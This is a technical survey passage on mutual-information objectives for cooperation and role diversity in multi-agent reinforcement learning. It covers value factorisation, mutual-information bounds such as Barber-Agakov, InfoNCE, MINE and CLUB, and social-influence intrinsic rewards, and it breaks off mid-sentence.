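# Mutual-information objectives for cooperation and role diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning

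## Cooperative teams that share a network, and why they explore and specialise poorly

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn to act as a team from one shared reward. As in other reinforcement learning, each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that chooses its next action from what it has observed) to collect more reward over an episode. This approach has uses in robot swarms, traffic control and sensor networks, where many devices work towards one goal and each has only its own view of the scene.

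In cooperative teams that share a network, agents often behave alike when they should divide the work, or the whole team settles early on a joint habit and never finds a better one. Since 2018, researchers have tried to fix both problems by adding a term to the training objective that raises or lowers mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. The variables might be an agent's index in the team and the path it takes, or the actions of two teammates. The case for adding such a term rests on how standard training methods work and where they fail, and a small maze illustrates most of this.

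### Four agents and four rooms

*Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test task called Pac-Men. Four agents start in a central room. Paths of length 4 (down), 8 (left), 8 (right) and 12 (up) lead to four outer rooms, each holding three dots of food. An agent sees only the 5 × 5 grid around itself, so three of the four paths are beyond its view. On each step the team earns one point per dot eaten, or −0.1 if no agent eats. New food appears only when no room has food left, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

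Suppose all four agents learn to take the short path. They eat three dots and earn −0.1 on all other steps, for a total near −7. A team that spread out would eat all twelve dots, and the rooms would refill. But −7 is better than the −10 of a team that never finds food, so training reinforces taking the short path. From then on, almost all of the agents' experience comes from the near room.

### The formal model

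The usual model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with a single true state $s$, which the agents do not observe directly. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ simultaneously, and these form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The state then changes to $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, each agent receives its own observation $o_i$, and the team receives a single reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. The goal is to find a set of policies, one per agent, that maximises the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards.

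In the maze, the state is the position of every agent and every remaining dot, and the observation is the 5 × 5 window. Because the reward is common, an agent that wanders into an empty corner while a teammate eats a dot receives the same point as the teammate. One window rarely gives an agent enough information, so its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i)$ depends on its trajectory $\tau_i$, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Finding the best policies exactly is impractical for all but small tasks. Amato gives the worst-case complexity as essentially doubly exponential, compared with polynomial for a fully observable problem.

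Most methods therefore learn approximate policies under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training usually happens in a simulator, so the learning algorithm can use the whole maze and every agent's trajectory. At run time, each agent chooses its actions using only its own trajectory.

### One utility per agent

Many CTDE methods learn an action-value function $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the expected discounted reward if the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and then follows its policies. Q-learning repeatedly moves $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q(s', \mathbf{a}')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. This maximum is hard to compute for a large team because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with five moves each have 625 joint actions,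 and twenty-seven have about 7 × 10¹⁸. Even with a perfect $Q$, an agent that sees only part of the state could not use it to find its own part of the best joint action.

Value factorisation avoids this problem by building the team's value from one utility per agent, $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$, which scores the agent's own actions given its own trajectory. The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the utilities. The agents maximise the sum by each picking their own highest-scoring action, which requires no communication.

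Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a plain sum is stricter than necessary. Their method, QMIX, passes the utilities of the chosen actions through a second network, the mixer, which outputs the team value $Q_{tot}$. The mixer obeys one condition, that raising any agent's utility never lowers the team value:

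$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX keeps the mixer's weights non-negative, so the joint value never falls when one agent's utility rises. This ensures that the agents' separate best choices form the best joint choice. Other networks compute the weights from the global state, so the same utilities can combine differently in different situations. All the networks train together end to end on the Q-learning target. The agents don't need the mixer after training because they choose actions using only their own utilities.

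A two-step game from the same work shows the benefit of this extra freedom. Agent 1 first chooses between a table that always gives a reward of 7 and one that gives 0, 1, 1 or 8, with 8 only if both agents pick action B. VDN cannot represent the second table as a sum of per-agent values. It estimated the reward of 8 as 6.51, so it chose the safe 7. QMIX learned the table correctly and received 8. However, QMIX cannot represent rewards where an agent's best action depends on what the others do at that moment, as when agents choose rooms in the maze.

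### What a shared network gains and costs

In most of these systems the agents also share parameters, so one neural network controls them all, taking each agent's own observations as input. The reason, according to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025), is that sharing multiplies each batch of training data by the number of matching agents. It also leaves fewer weights to learn and lets every agent learn from what any one of them discovers.

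The gain from sharing a network can be large. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared the same policy-gradient method with and without sharing on ten battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small combat tasks. Sharing performed better on all ten. The difference was trivial on an easy map, where the shared network won 100% of games and separate networks won 99.1%. On `6h_vs_8z`, where six units face eight, the shared network won 88.3% and separate networks won 11.4%.

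Sharing a network also makes agents behave alike, because similar inputs produce similar outputs. In the maze, all four agents begin in the same room with nearly the same view, so a shared policy sends them the same way. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a one-step game to show how much reward this can lose in the worst case. An even number $n$ of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 only if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. Agents that share a policy all choose 1 with the same probability $p$, so they produce a winning pattern with probability $2p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}$. This probability is highest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals $2/2^n$, which is one half for two agents, one eighth for four and 1/128 for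 eight.

Nothing in that game distinguishes the agents, but in practice people usually append each agent's index to its observation. A large enough network could then represent a different policy for every index, though training may not find those policies. Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared three set-ups on two toy games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. With sixteen agents in the first game, separate networks scored 0.64, a shared network 0.06, and a shared network with indices only 0.13. The order reversed in the second game, where the shared network scored 1.00, the shared network with indices 0.55, and separate networks 0.07. The networks were tiny and the runs short, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

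Tessera and colleagues trace the failure of agent indices to conflicting gradients. Two agents with similar observations but different jobs push the same weights in opposite directions. When they removed the observations and left only the index as input, the conflict nearly disappeared and the score in the first game rose, even though the network received less information.

Sharing a network helps a lot in StarCraft battles and hurts a lot in a game that rewards agents for being different, because different behaviour suits each task. Agents in a StarCraft battle do well to shoot the same enemy together, and Tessera and colleagues list SMAX, a benchmark modelled on those battles, as a task that calls for uniform behaviour. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) derives a general condition for when diversity helps, in a simplified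 setting where each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. Suppose a task's score is the largest effort that any one agent gives it, and the team's reward is the average score. Four agents with four tasks then earn at most 1/4 if they all divide their effort identically, and 1 if each takes a different task. If the score is instead the smallest effort, so that a task needs every agent, specialising gains nothing. The maze resembles the first case, because one agent can empty a room as well as four can.

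Amir and colleagues also found that in embodied tasks the advantage of specialised teams disappeared as the agents' observations became richer. Identical networks can behave differently if their inputs differ enough. The tendency to act alike is therefore most harmful when agents have similar observations but are rewarded for acting differently. Full sharing remains a standard baseline, and *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as the homogeneous one.

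### Random steps taken separately

A team stuck in the near room could still escape if it explored well. QMIX and related methods normally explore with the epsilon-greedy rule. On each step, an agent takes its highest-scoring action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a uniformly random one with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the other agents. Li and colleagues, for instance, lowered $\epsilon$ from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 500,000 steps and held it there.

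With $\epsilon$ at 0.05 and five possible moves, an agent that already prefers the short path makes any particular other move with probability 0.01 at each step. To reach the upper room by the long path, it would need to make twelve such moves in a row, because any greedy step in between takes it back the way it came. The probability of that is 10⁻²⁴. Early in training, when $\epsilon$ is near 1, agents do wander onto the other paths, but all four do so at once, and they cannot tell from the shared reward whose move earned it.

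Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, use the term committed exploration for exploratory behaviour that the agents keep up together over many steps, which is missing here. More randomness is only a partial substitute. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) found that stretching the decay of $\epsilon$ from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised QMIX's win rate on `6h_vs_8z` by 38%, while stretching it to a million made learning collapse. Tuning evidently accounts for some of what looks like an exploration problem, though a decay schedule seems unlikely to get four agents into four different rooms.

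### Intrinsic rewards and the tasks that test them

The other option is to change what the agents learn from. An intrinsic reward is a reward that the learning algorithm computes itself and adds to the one from the task:

$$r = r^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}.$$

In the maze, $r^{\text{int}}$ might reward an agent for taking a path that its teammates do not take. The extra reward is used only during training, so execution stays decentralised. However, the team no longer optimises the task's reward alone, so the weight $\beta$ must be chosen carefully. Li and colleagues set it at 0.15 for Pac-Men and as low as 0.01 for one StarCraft map. Some methods instead add the extra term directly to the training loss, where it also needs a weight.

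Four families of tasks recur in the experiments. In SMAC, a team of StarCraft II units fights units controlled by the game's scripted AI. Each unit on the team is controlled by its own agent, which has a limited sight range. Teams have 2 to 27 agents, maps are rated easy, hard or super hard, and the usual score is the share of games won. In Google Research Football, agents control players who attack a scripted defence. Rewards can be very sparse (in Li and colleagues' version they come only at the end of the game), but in Yu and colleagues' set-up each agent observes the full state, so partial observability matters little.

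The particle environments are simple two-dimensional worlds where small discs move around a square box. In the Reference task, each of two agents knows only the other's target and has to communicate it. Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, from 2 to 17 in Tessera and colleagues' experiments. Its actions are continuous forces, so methods that pick the best action from a short list need changes before they can be used.

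The mutual-information methods differ mainly in which two variables they connect. Most increase the mutual information between the two. For the last pair in the table, some methods also decrease it when the behaviour it captures is bad.

| First variable | Second variable | What high mutual information looks like in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A latent variable $z$, which the whole team receives at the start of an episode | The team's joint trajectory | Each value of $z$ goes with its own way of distributing the team over the rooms |
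| An agent's role $\rho$, a learned vector that can change during the episode | That agent's own trajectory | Agents with different roles take different paths, and the path gives the role away |
| An agent's identity, its index in the team | That agent's own trajectory | Agent 3 reliably goes up, so an observer could name it from its path |
| One agent's action | Another agent's action | When one agent turns left, its neighbour's choice shifts in a predictable way |
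| The global state | The team's joint action | The team's combined move varies with the situation, such as which rooms still hold food, and follows closely from it |

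## Mutual information and the bounds that make it trainable

To raise or lower the mutual information between two variables, a training algorithm has to estimate it from recorded episodes. The exact value can almost never be computed, so the methods use a computable lower or upper bound instead. Much of their behavior, including some of their failures, depends on which bound they use and whether its conditions hold.

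### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete random variable $X$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. If someone picks an agent at random from a team of four, its identity has an entropy of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which agent it is. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

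$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right].$$

Mutual information is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. The right-hand form is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p/q]$, which measures how poorly a distribution $q$ approximates $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and nearly every bound in this field comes from this property.

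Suppose each of the four agents in the four-room maze has a different favourite room, which it enters 70% of the time, and enters each of the other three rooms 10% of the time. An observer sees an agent arrive in a room but does not know which agent it is. Before the arrival, the four agents are equally likely, so the observer's uncertainty is 2 bits. Afterwards, their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Seeing the room therefore gives the observer 0.64 bits of information about the agent's identity.

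That calculation needed only sixteen probabilities, one for each agent and room. The methods usually require the information carried by a whole trajectory, and an episode of 100 steps with five possible moves allows about 8 × 10⁶⁹ action sequences. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that exact computation is feasible only when the variables are discrete, so the sum can be evaluated, or when the distributions belong to a few known families. Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, trace the difficulty to the entropy of the output, which is a mixture over every possible input. Teams make the calculation harder because the probability that agent 3 sees a particular sequence of observations depends on the hidden state and on its teammates' actions, and their policies keep changing during training.

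### A classifier gives a lower bound

Barber and Agakov's solution, from 2003, replaces the unknown distribution with a learned guess. Let $z$ be a variable that the algorithm draws itself, such as an agent's index or a latent variable, and let $x$ be the behaviour that follows. The posterior $p(z \mid x)$, the true probability of each $z$ given the behaviour, is unknown. A neural network $q(z \mid x)$ learns to approximate it by guessing $z$ from $x$. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ inside the definition gives

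$$I(z;x) = H(z) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(z \mid x) \,\|\, q(z \mid x))\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side smaller:

$$I(z;x) \;\geq\; H(z) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid x)].$$

This is the Barber-Agakov bound. It holds for any $q$, and the gap is exactly the dropped KL term, which measures the classifier's average error. Because $-\mathbb{E}[\log q(z \mid x)]$ is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers, ordinary classifier training tightens the bound. The entropy $H(z)$ is known here because the algorithm sets the distribution of $z$. In other settings it may be unknown, but Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) note in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the bound can still be maximised if the entropy is constant.

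The four agents show what the bound does in practice. A classifier sees the room and guesses the agent whose favourite it is. It is right 70% of the time. If it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, it puts 0.7 on its guess and 0.1 on each other agent. The bound is then

$$2 + 0.7 \log_2 0.7 + 0.3 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.64 \text{ bits},$$

which is the true value. Now take a classifier that makes the same guesses but puts 0.97 on each of them and 0.01 on each alternative. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the bound falls to

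$$2 + 0.7 \log_2 0.97 + 0.3 \log_2 0.01 \approx -0.02 \text{ bits}.$$

This lower bound of −0.02 bits is valid but useless, since mutual information is never negative. The agents have not changed, but the classifier's overconfidence on the 30% of guesses it got wrong lowered the bound by 0.67 bits. A classifier's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to the bound it gives.

### The bound as a reward

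Since $H(z) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(z)]$, the whole bound is the average of one quantity that the algorithm can compute for each sample. That quantity can serve as an intrinsic reward:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \log q(z \mid x) - \log p(z).$$

The reward is positive when the classifier gives the true $z$ more probability than chance. With the calibrated classifier above, an agent that enters its favourite room receives $\log_2(0.7/0.25) \approx 1.49$ bits, and one that enters another room receives about −1.32. The policy learns to produce behaviour that reveals $z$ while the classifier learns to infer $z$ from it, and both updates raise the same bound.

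Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC), used this reward to teach a single agent a repertoire of behaviours without any task. The agent draws an option, a policy it follows until termination, and is then rewarded according to how well the classifier can infer the option from the final state. In one test, the agent had 30 equally likely options and moved on a grid where a random push followed each step with probability 0.2. A confident, correct inference earned close to $\log 30$, about 3.4 nats. After training, the options ended in different, compact regions of the grid. Gregor and colleagues interpret the average reward as the logarithm of the number of options that differ in their effects, so two options that always end in the same place count as one.

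*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), changed three things. The classifier looks at every state instead of only the last, so the agent gets a reward at each step. The distribution $p(z)$ over skills (DIAYN's name for the behaviours) stays fixed and uniform, whereas VIC can also learn it. And each skill acts as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. For states $S$, actions $A$ and skills $Z$, the full objective is

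$$I(S;Z) + H(A \mid S) - I(A;Z \mid S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z).$$

The negative term on the left discourages skills that differ only in their actions. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move, so a difference in grip should not count as a different skill.

On simulated robots, DIAYN produced running, hopping and flipping without any task reward. The fixed distribution turned out to matter. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran VIC with a learned one on a simulated running robot, it soon sampled only a handful of skills. Skills that were already diverse came up more often, so only they got the practice to improve. With a uniform distribution, $\log p(z)$ is a constant, and *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) points out that the reward then doesn't need it. (This is strictly true only if all episodes have the same length, since otherwise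 a constant per step rewards longer or shorter ones.)

*UpSkill* (2026) adapts the same objective to get varied answers from language models. In multi-agent work, MAVEN applies the Barber-Agakov bound to a latent variable that the whole team shares.

A high value of this objective does not guarantee useful variety. As Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable. They address this by having skills act randomly, because a skill that moves at random will enter states its neighbours visit unless it stays well away from them. This remedy has limits, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs an environment that shows them. Two skills there can reach the objective's maximum by each starting with an action that labels the skill, then moving at random. A policy that takes another action, READ, explores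 strictly better than any pair of skills that reaches the maximum, and at most one skill in such a pair can ever take READ.

### Scoring pairs instead of classifying

A classifier works well when $z$ takes one of a few values. If both variables are complicated, such as two agents' trajectories, $q$ would have to assign a probability to a whole trajectory, which is hard to model. Three other estimators avoid this by training a network $f(x,y)$, called the critic, that only has to score how well $x$ and $y$ go together.

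InfoNCE sets the critic a matching task. Take a real pair $(x, y_1)$ and mix $y_1$ with $K-1$ unrelated values $y_2, \dots, y_K$, the partners of other samples. The critic has to score $y_1$ above the rest:

$$I(X;Y) \;\geq\; \log K + \mathbb{E}\Big[f(x,y_1) - \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(x,y_j)}\Big].$$

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the bound with a derivation that relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues later proved it without one. The sum includes the real pair's own term, so the bracket can never be positive and the estimate can never exceed $\log K$. With a batch of 64, the ceiling is 6 bits. That is enough to tell four agents apart, but the mutual information between two long trajectories can be far higher. In return, the estimate has low variance.

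Belghazi and colleagues' estimator, MINE, has no such ceiling. It rests on a bound due to Donsker and Varadhan:

$$I(X;Y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f(x,y)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big].$$

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over mismatched pairs made by shuffling the $y$ values within a batch. The critic learns by gradient ascent to score real pairs high and mismatched ones low. However, the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average, which also biases the gradients. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias with a moving average over batches. Poole and colleagues showed that MINE's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information once samples replace the exact averages, and *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) still lists this and high variance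 among MINE's faults.

The variance comes from the exponential. A few rare mismatched pairs with very large scores can dominate the second average, and most batches don't contain any. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that for a variant of MINE without the logarithm, even a perfect critic has a variance of at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$ with $n$ mismatched samples, where $I$ is in nats. MINE's variance approaches the same lower limit for large batches. At 2 bits and $n = 128$, the limit is 0.02, which is harmless. At 10 nats it is 172, which means a standard deviation of about 13 when the true value is 10.

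A third objective keeps the critic but swaps the exponential for the softplus function, $\mathrm{sp}(t) = \log(1+e^t)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[-\mathrm{sp}(-f(x,y))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[\mathrm{sp}(f(x,y))\big].$$

This is the negative of the usual loss for a classifier that separates real pairs from mismatched ones. It estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to constants. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018), in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, found it more stable than MINE's form when training image encoders, and insensitive to the number of mismatched pairs. They also computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence and mutual information exactly on random discrete distributions and found that they rose together almost monotonically. With the best critic, the estimate runs from $-2\log 2$, when the variables are independent,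 up to 0, so it can be used to increase mutual information but not to measure it.

### Upper bounds, for reducing information

Some methods need to reduce the mutual information between two variables, and a lower bound is unsuitable for this. The overconfident classifier above took the lower bound from 0.64 bits to −0.02 without any change in the agents. An algorithm that minimised the bound could lower it just by making its classifier worse, without reducing the mutual information.

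CLUB, introduced by Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, is an upper bound built from the conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$:

$$I(X;Y) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[\log p(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}[\log p(y \mid x)].$$

The bound compares how likely $y$ is given its real partner with how likely it is given a random one. It holds because the second term replaces $\mathbb{E}[\log p(y)]$, and the logarithm is concave, so the average of $\log p(y \mid x)$ over all $x$ is never more than $\log p(y)$, with equality only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

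In practice $p(y \mid x)$ is usually unknown, and a network $q(y \mid x)$ has to replace it. The guarantee then becomes conditional. Writing $q(x,y) = p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$, the learned version is an upper bound if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y) \,\|\, q(x,y)\big) \leq \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)p(y) \,\|\, q(x,y)\big).$$

In words, the model has to fit the real pairs at least as well as it fits the mismatched ones. Cheng and colleagues show that if it doesn't, the estimate is still off by no more than the model's error, $\mathrm{KL}(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, q(y \mid x))$, which is reassuring only when that error is small.

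The maze example shows both the looseness and the failure. Each room is equally likely overall, so the probability of an agent given a room equals the probability of that room given the agent. One model can therefore supply both bounds. The true mutual information is 0.64 bits throughout.

| Probability the model puts on the favourite | Barber-Agakov lower bound (bits) | CLUB with that model (bits) |
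|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.64 | 1.26 |
| 0.97 (overconfident) | −0.02 | 2.97 |
| 0.25 (knows nothing) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the correct model, CLUB is nearly twice the true value. With the overconfident model, it is still an upper bound, but it exceeds the 2 bits that an identity can contain. The last row shows the dangerous case, a model that has learned nothing. It fits mismatched pairs perfectly and real ones badly, so the condition fails and CLUB gives an estimate of zero when the true value is 0.64 bits. Agents' behaviour shifts as they learn, so a model fitted to earlier episodes can drift towards this case. PMIC, a multi-agent method from 2022, uses CLUB to lower mutual information and a MINE-type estimator to raise it.

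### Which way an approximation errs

These results follow a general rule. Mutual information is the average of a log-ratio, $\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)$, where $c$ is whatever conditions the behaviour. Suppose a method replaces the numerator with a model $q(x \mid c)$ and the marginal $p(x)$ in the denominator with a model $r(x)$. The error of the resulting estimate is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(x \mid c)}{r(x)}\right] - I(X;C) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, r(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x \mid c) \,\|\, q(x \mid c))\big].$$

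Approximating the numerator can only lower the estimate, and approximating the denominator can only raise it. A method that approximates just one of them therefore gives a bound on the mutual information. Approximating both gives no bound, because the two errors have opposite signs and nobody knows which is larger. If such an estimate rises during training, the agents may have become more distinct, or $r$ may have become less accurate.

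The Barber-Agakov bound avoids this problem when the algorithm draws $z$ itself, because the denominator $p(z)$ is then known exactly. CDS instead compares each agent's behaviour with a team-wide average, so it has to approximate a marginal.

An estimator that isn't a bound can still be accurate in practice. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) tested one that models both distributions and subtracts one entropy from the other. On synthetic Gaussian data with a true value of 106.3 nats and batches of 128, it gave 104.2. InfoNCE gave 4.85, its ceiling of $\ln 128$, and MINE gave 34.6 even after they tuned it against the true value. But one of the models in that test had exactly the right form for the data, and the other had a closely related form. Models of agents' trajectories don't have that advantage. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive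 Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found no estimator that was best overall. Those that model the distributions did better when the mutual information was large, while critic-based ones needed a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true value.

### Limits from samples and from entropy

McAllester and Stratos also proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable. If a procedure takes $N$ samples and returns a number that is a valid lower bound with 99% probability, whatever the underlying distribution, then with at least 96% probability that number is at most $2 \ln N + 5$ nats. A million samples can therefore guarantee at most about 33 nats, and guaranteeing 100 would take more than 10²⁰ samples. This is because an event with probability $1/N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing among $N$ samples, so the bound has to allow for events missing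 from the sample.

The theorem concerns procedures that assume nothing about the distribution. It matters less when the algorithm draws $z$ from a known distribution, because the Barber-Agakov bound is then a plain sample average plus a known constant. It matters least when the information is small to begin with, and for agent identity it always is. Conditional entropy is never negative for a discrete variable, so

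$$I(X;Y) \leq H(X).$$

The mutual information between a discrete variable and anything else is at most the variable's entropy. For the identity of one of $n$ equally likely agents, this limit is $\log n$, which is 2 bits for a team of four and about 4.75 bits for a team of 27. Continuous variables, such as a learned role vector, have no such limit.

The ceiling makes identity information easy to estimate, but it also means that once a classifier can identify every agent with certainty, further differences in behaviour can't increase the reward. In the maze, four agents that all go to the near room but each always stop on their own tile reach 2 bits, the same as four agents that each go to a different room.

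## Rewarding agents for influencing and predicting teammates, from 2018

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the earliest of these methods, which rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. It connects two agents' actions directly, with no role or latent variable between them.

### Influence as a reward

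Suppose agent $k$ acts first, and agent $j$ sees that action before choosing its own. The algorithm computes $k$'s influence on $j$ in four steps.

1. Agent $k$ takes action $a_k$, and $j$'s policy network outputs $p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)$, the probabilities of $j$'s possible moves given $k$'s action and $j$'s own view $s_j$.
2. The algorithm swaps $a_k$ for other actions that $k$ could have taken, known as counterfactual actions. It holds $j$'s view and memory fixed and runs $j$'s network again for each one.
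3. It averages the resulting distributions, weighting each by the probability that $k$ would have chosen that action. This gives $j$'s marginal policy $p(a_j \mid s_j)$, or how $j$ would behave on average if it ignored $k$.
4. It takes the KL divergence between the first distribution and the marginal one, and sums it over all the agents that $k$ can influence:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j) \,\|\, p(a_j \mid s_j)\big).$$

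Agent $k$ then learns from $\alpha e_k + \beta c_k$, where $e_k$ is its reward from the game.

The link to mutual information takes two lines. Agent $k$ draws its actions from $p(a_k \mid s)$, so its average influence on $j$ in a given situation $s$ is

$$\sum_{a_k} p(a_k \mid s)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(a_j \mid a_k, s) \,\|\, p(a_j \mid s)\big) = \sum_{a_k, a_j} p(a_k, a_j \mid s) \log \frac{p(a_j \mid a_k, s)}{p(a_j \mid s)}.$$

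Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(a_k \mid s)$ turns the right-hand side into the definition of $I(A_k; A_j \mid s)$. The algorithm has $j$'s actual policy network, so it needs no learned classifier or critic here.

Jaques and colleagues reward the divergence for the action $k$ actually took, so $k$ can learn which of its actions had an effect. The size of this reward depends heavily on how rare the action is. Say $k$ goes left 10% of the time and right 90%, and $j$ copies it 90% of the time. Going left earns $k$ 1.79 bits, and going right earns 0.04. The average, 0.21 bits, is the mutual information. The reward therefore pushes $k$ to go left more often, until it mixes the two evenly and earns 0.53 bits for either.

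### Results in games with mixed motives

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward on two social dilemmas, games in which each agent does better in the short run by exploiting the others but everyone does better if all cooperate. Five agents with separate networks each maximise their own reward, so the games are not fully cooperative, as a Dec-POMDP is. An agent gains 1 point per apple. It can also fire a beam, losing 1 point itself and making any agent it hits lose 50. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply.

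The scores below are the final total reward of all five agents. The second row shows an earlier method that penalises agents for unequal rewards and requires each agent to see the others' rewards.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training (A3C, a policy-gradient method) | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, others see the influencer's action | 190 | 1073 |
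| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat standard training, but none beat the earlier method in both games. Each result comes from the best hyperparameters in a random search, with five random seeds. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues also left out seeds in which one agent never learned to pick apples, since one fewer picker inflates the total reward.

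In Cleanup, one influencer learned to move only when it was going for an apple. A neighbour with a narrower view could infer from this movement that an apple had appeared, and changed course in response. This coordination is useful, but it depends on the neighbour having something to learn from the influencer. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in ways that don't help them.

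The second version reduces this risk by moving the influence into a message channel. Each agent sends a symbol that the others see on the next step, and the influence reward trains only the part of the network that chooses symbols. The listeners choose their movements for game reward alone, so they have no reason to react to a useless symbol. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the symbol-choosing part no game reward. Across 100 training runs, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

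In the third version, agents no longer need access to each other's networks. Each agent trains a model that predicts the other agents' next actions from their previous actions and its own view, and uses this model to compute the counterfactuals. An inaccurate model makes the reward noisy, so an agent is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see. The reward is for the influence of $k$'s action at one step on $j$'s action at the next, which lets every agent influence every other. In the first version, influencers had to act first and could not be influenced.

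These results are weaker evidence that rewarding influence helps teams with a shared reward. When Jaques and colleagues added 0.85 of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, the collective reward rose in both games without any influence term, although some agents in Cleanup then earned nothing. A cooperative team already shares its reward, so it may already have part of the gain that influence produced here.

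### Influence on what happens to a teammate

An agent can also matter to a teammate without changing the teammate's decisions, for example by opening a door that the teammate is already trying to walk through. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, reward this kind of influence in fully cooperative tasks. Their first method, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), uses the information that agent 1's state and action carry about agent 2's next state, given agent 2's own state and action. Agent 1 receives

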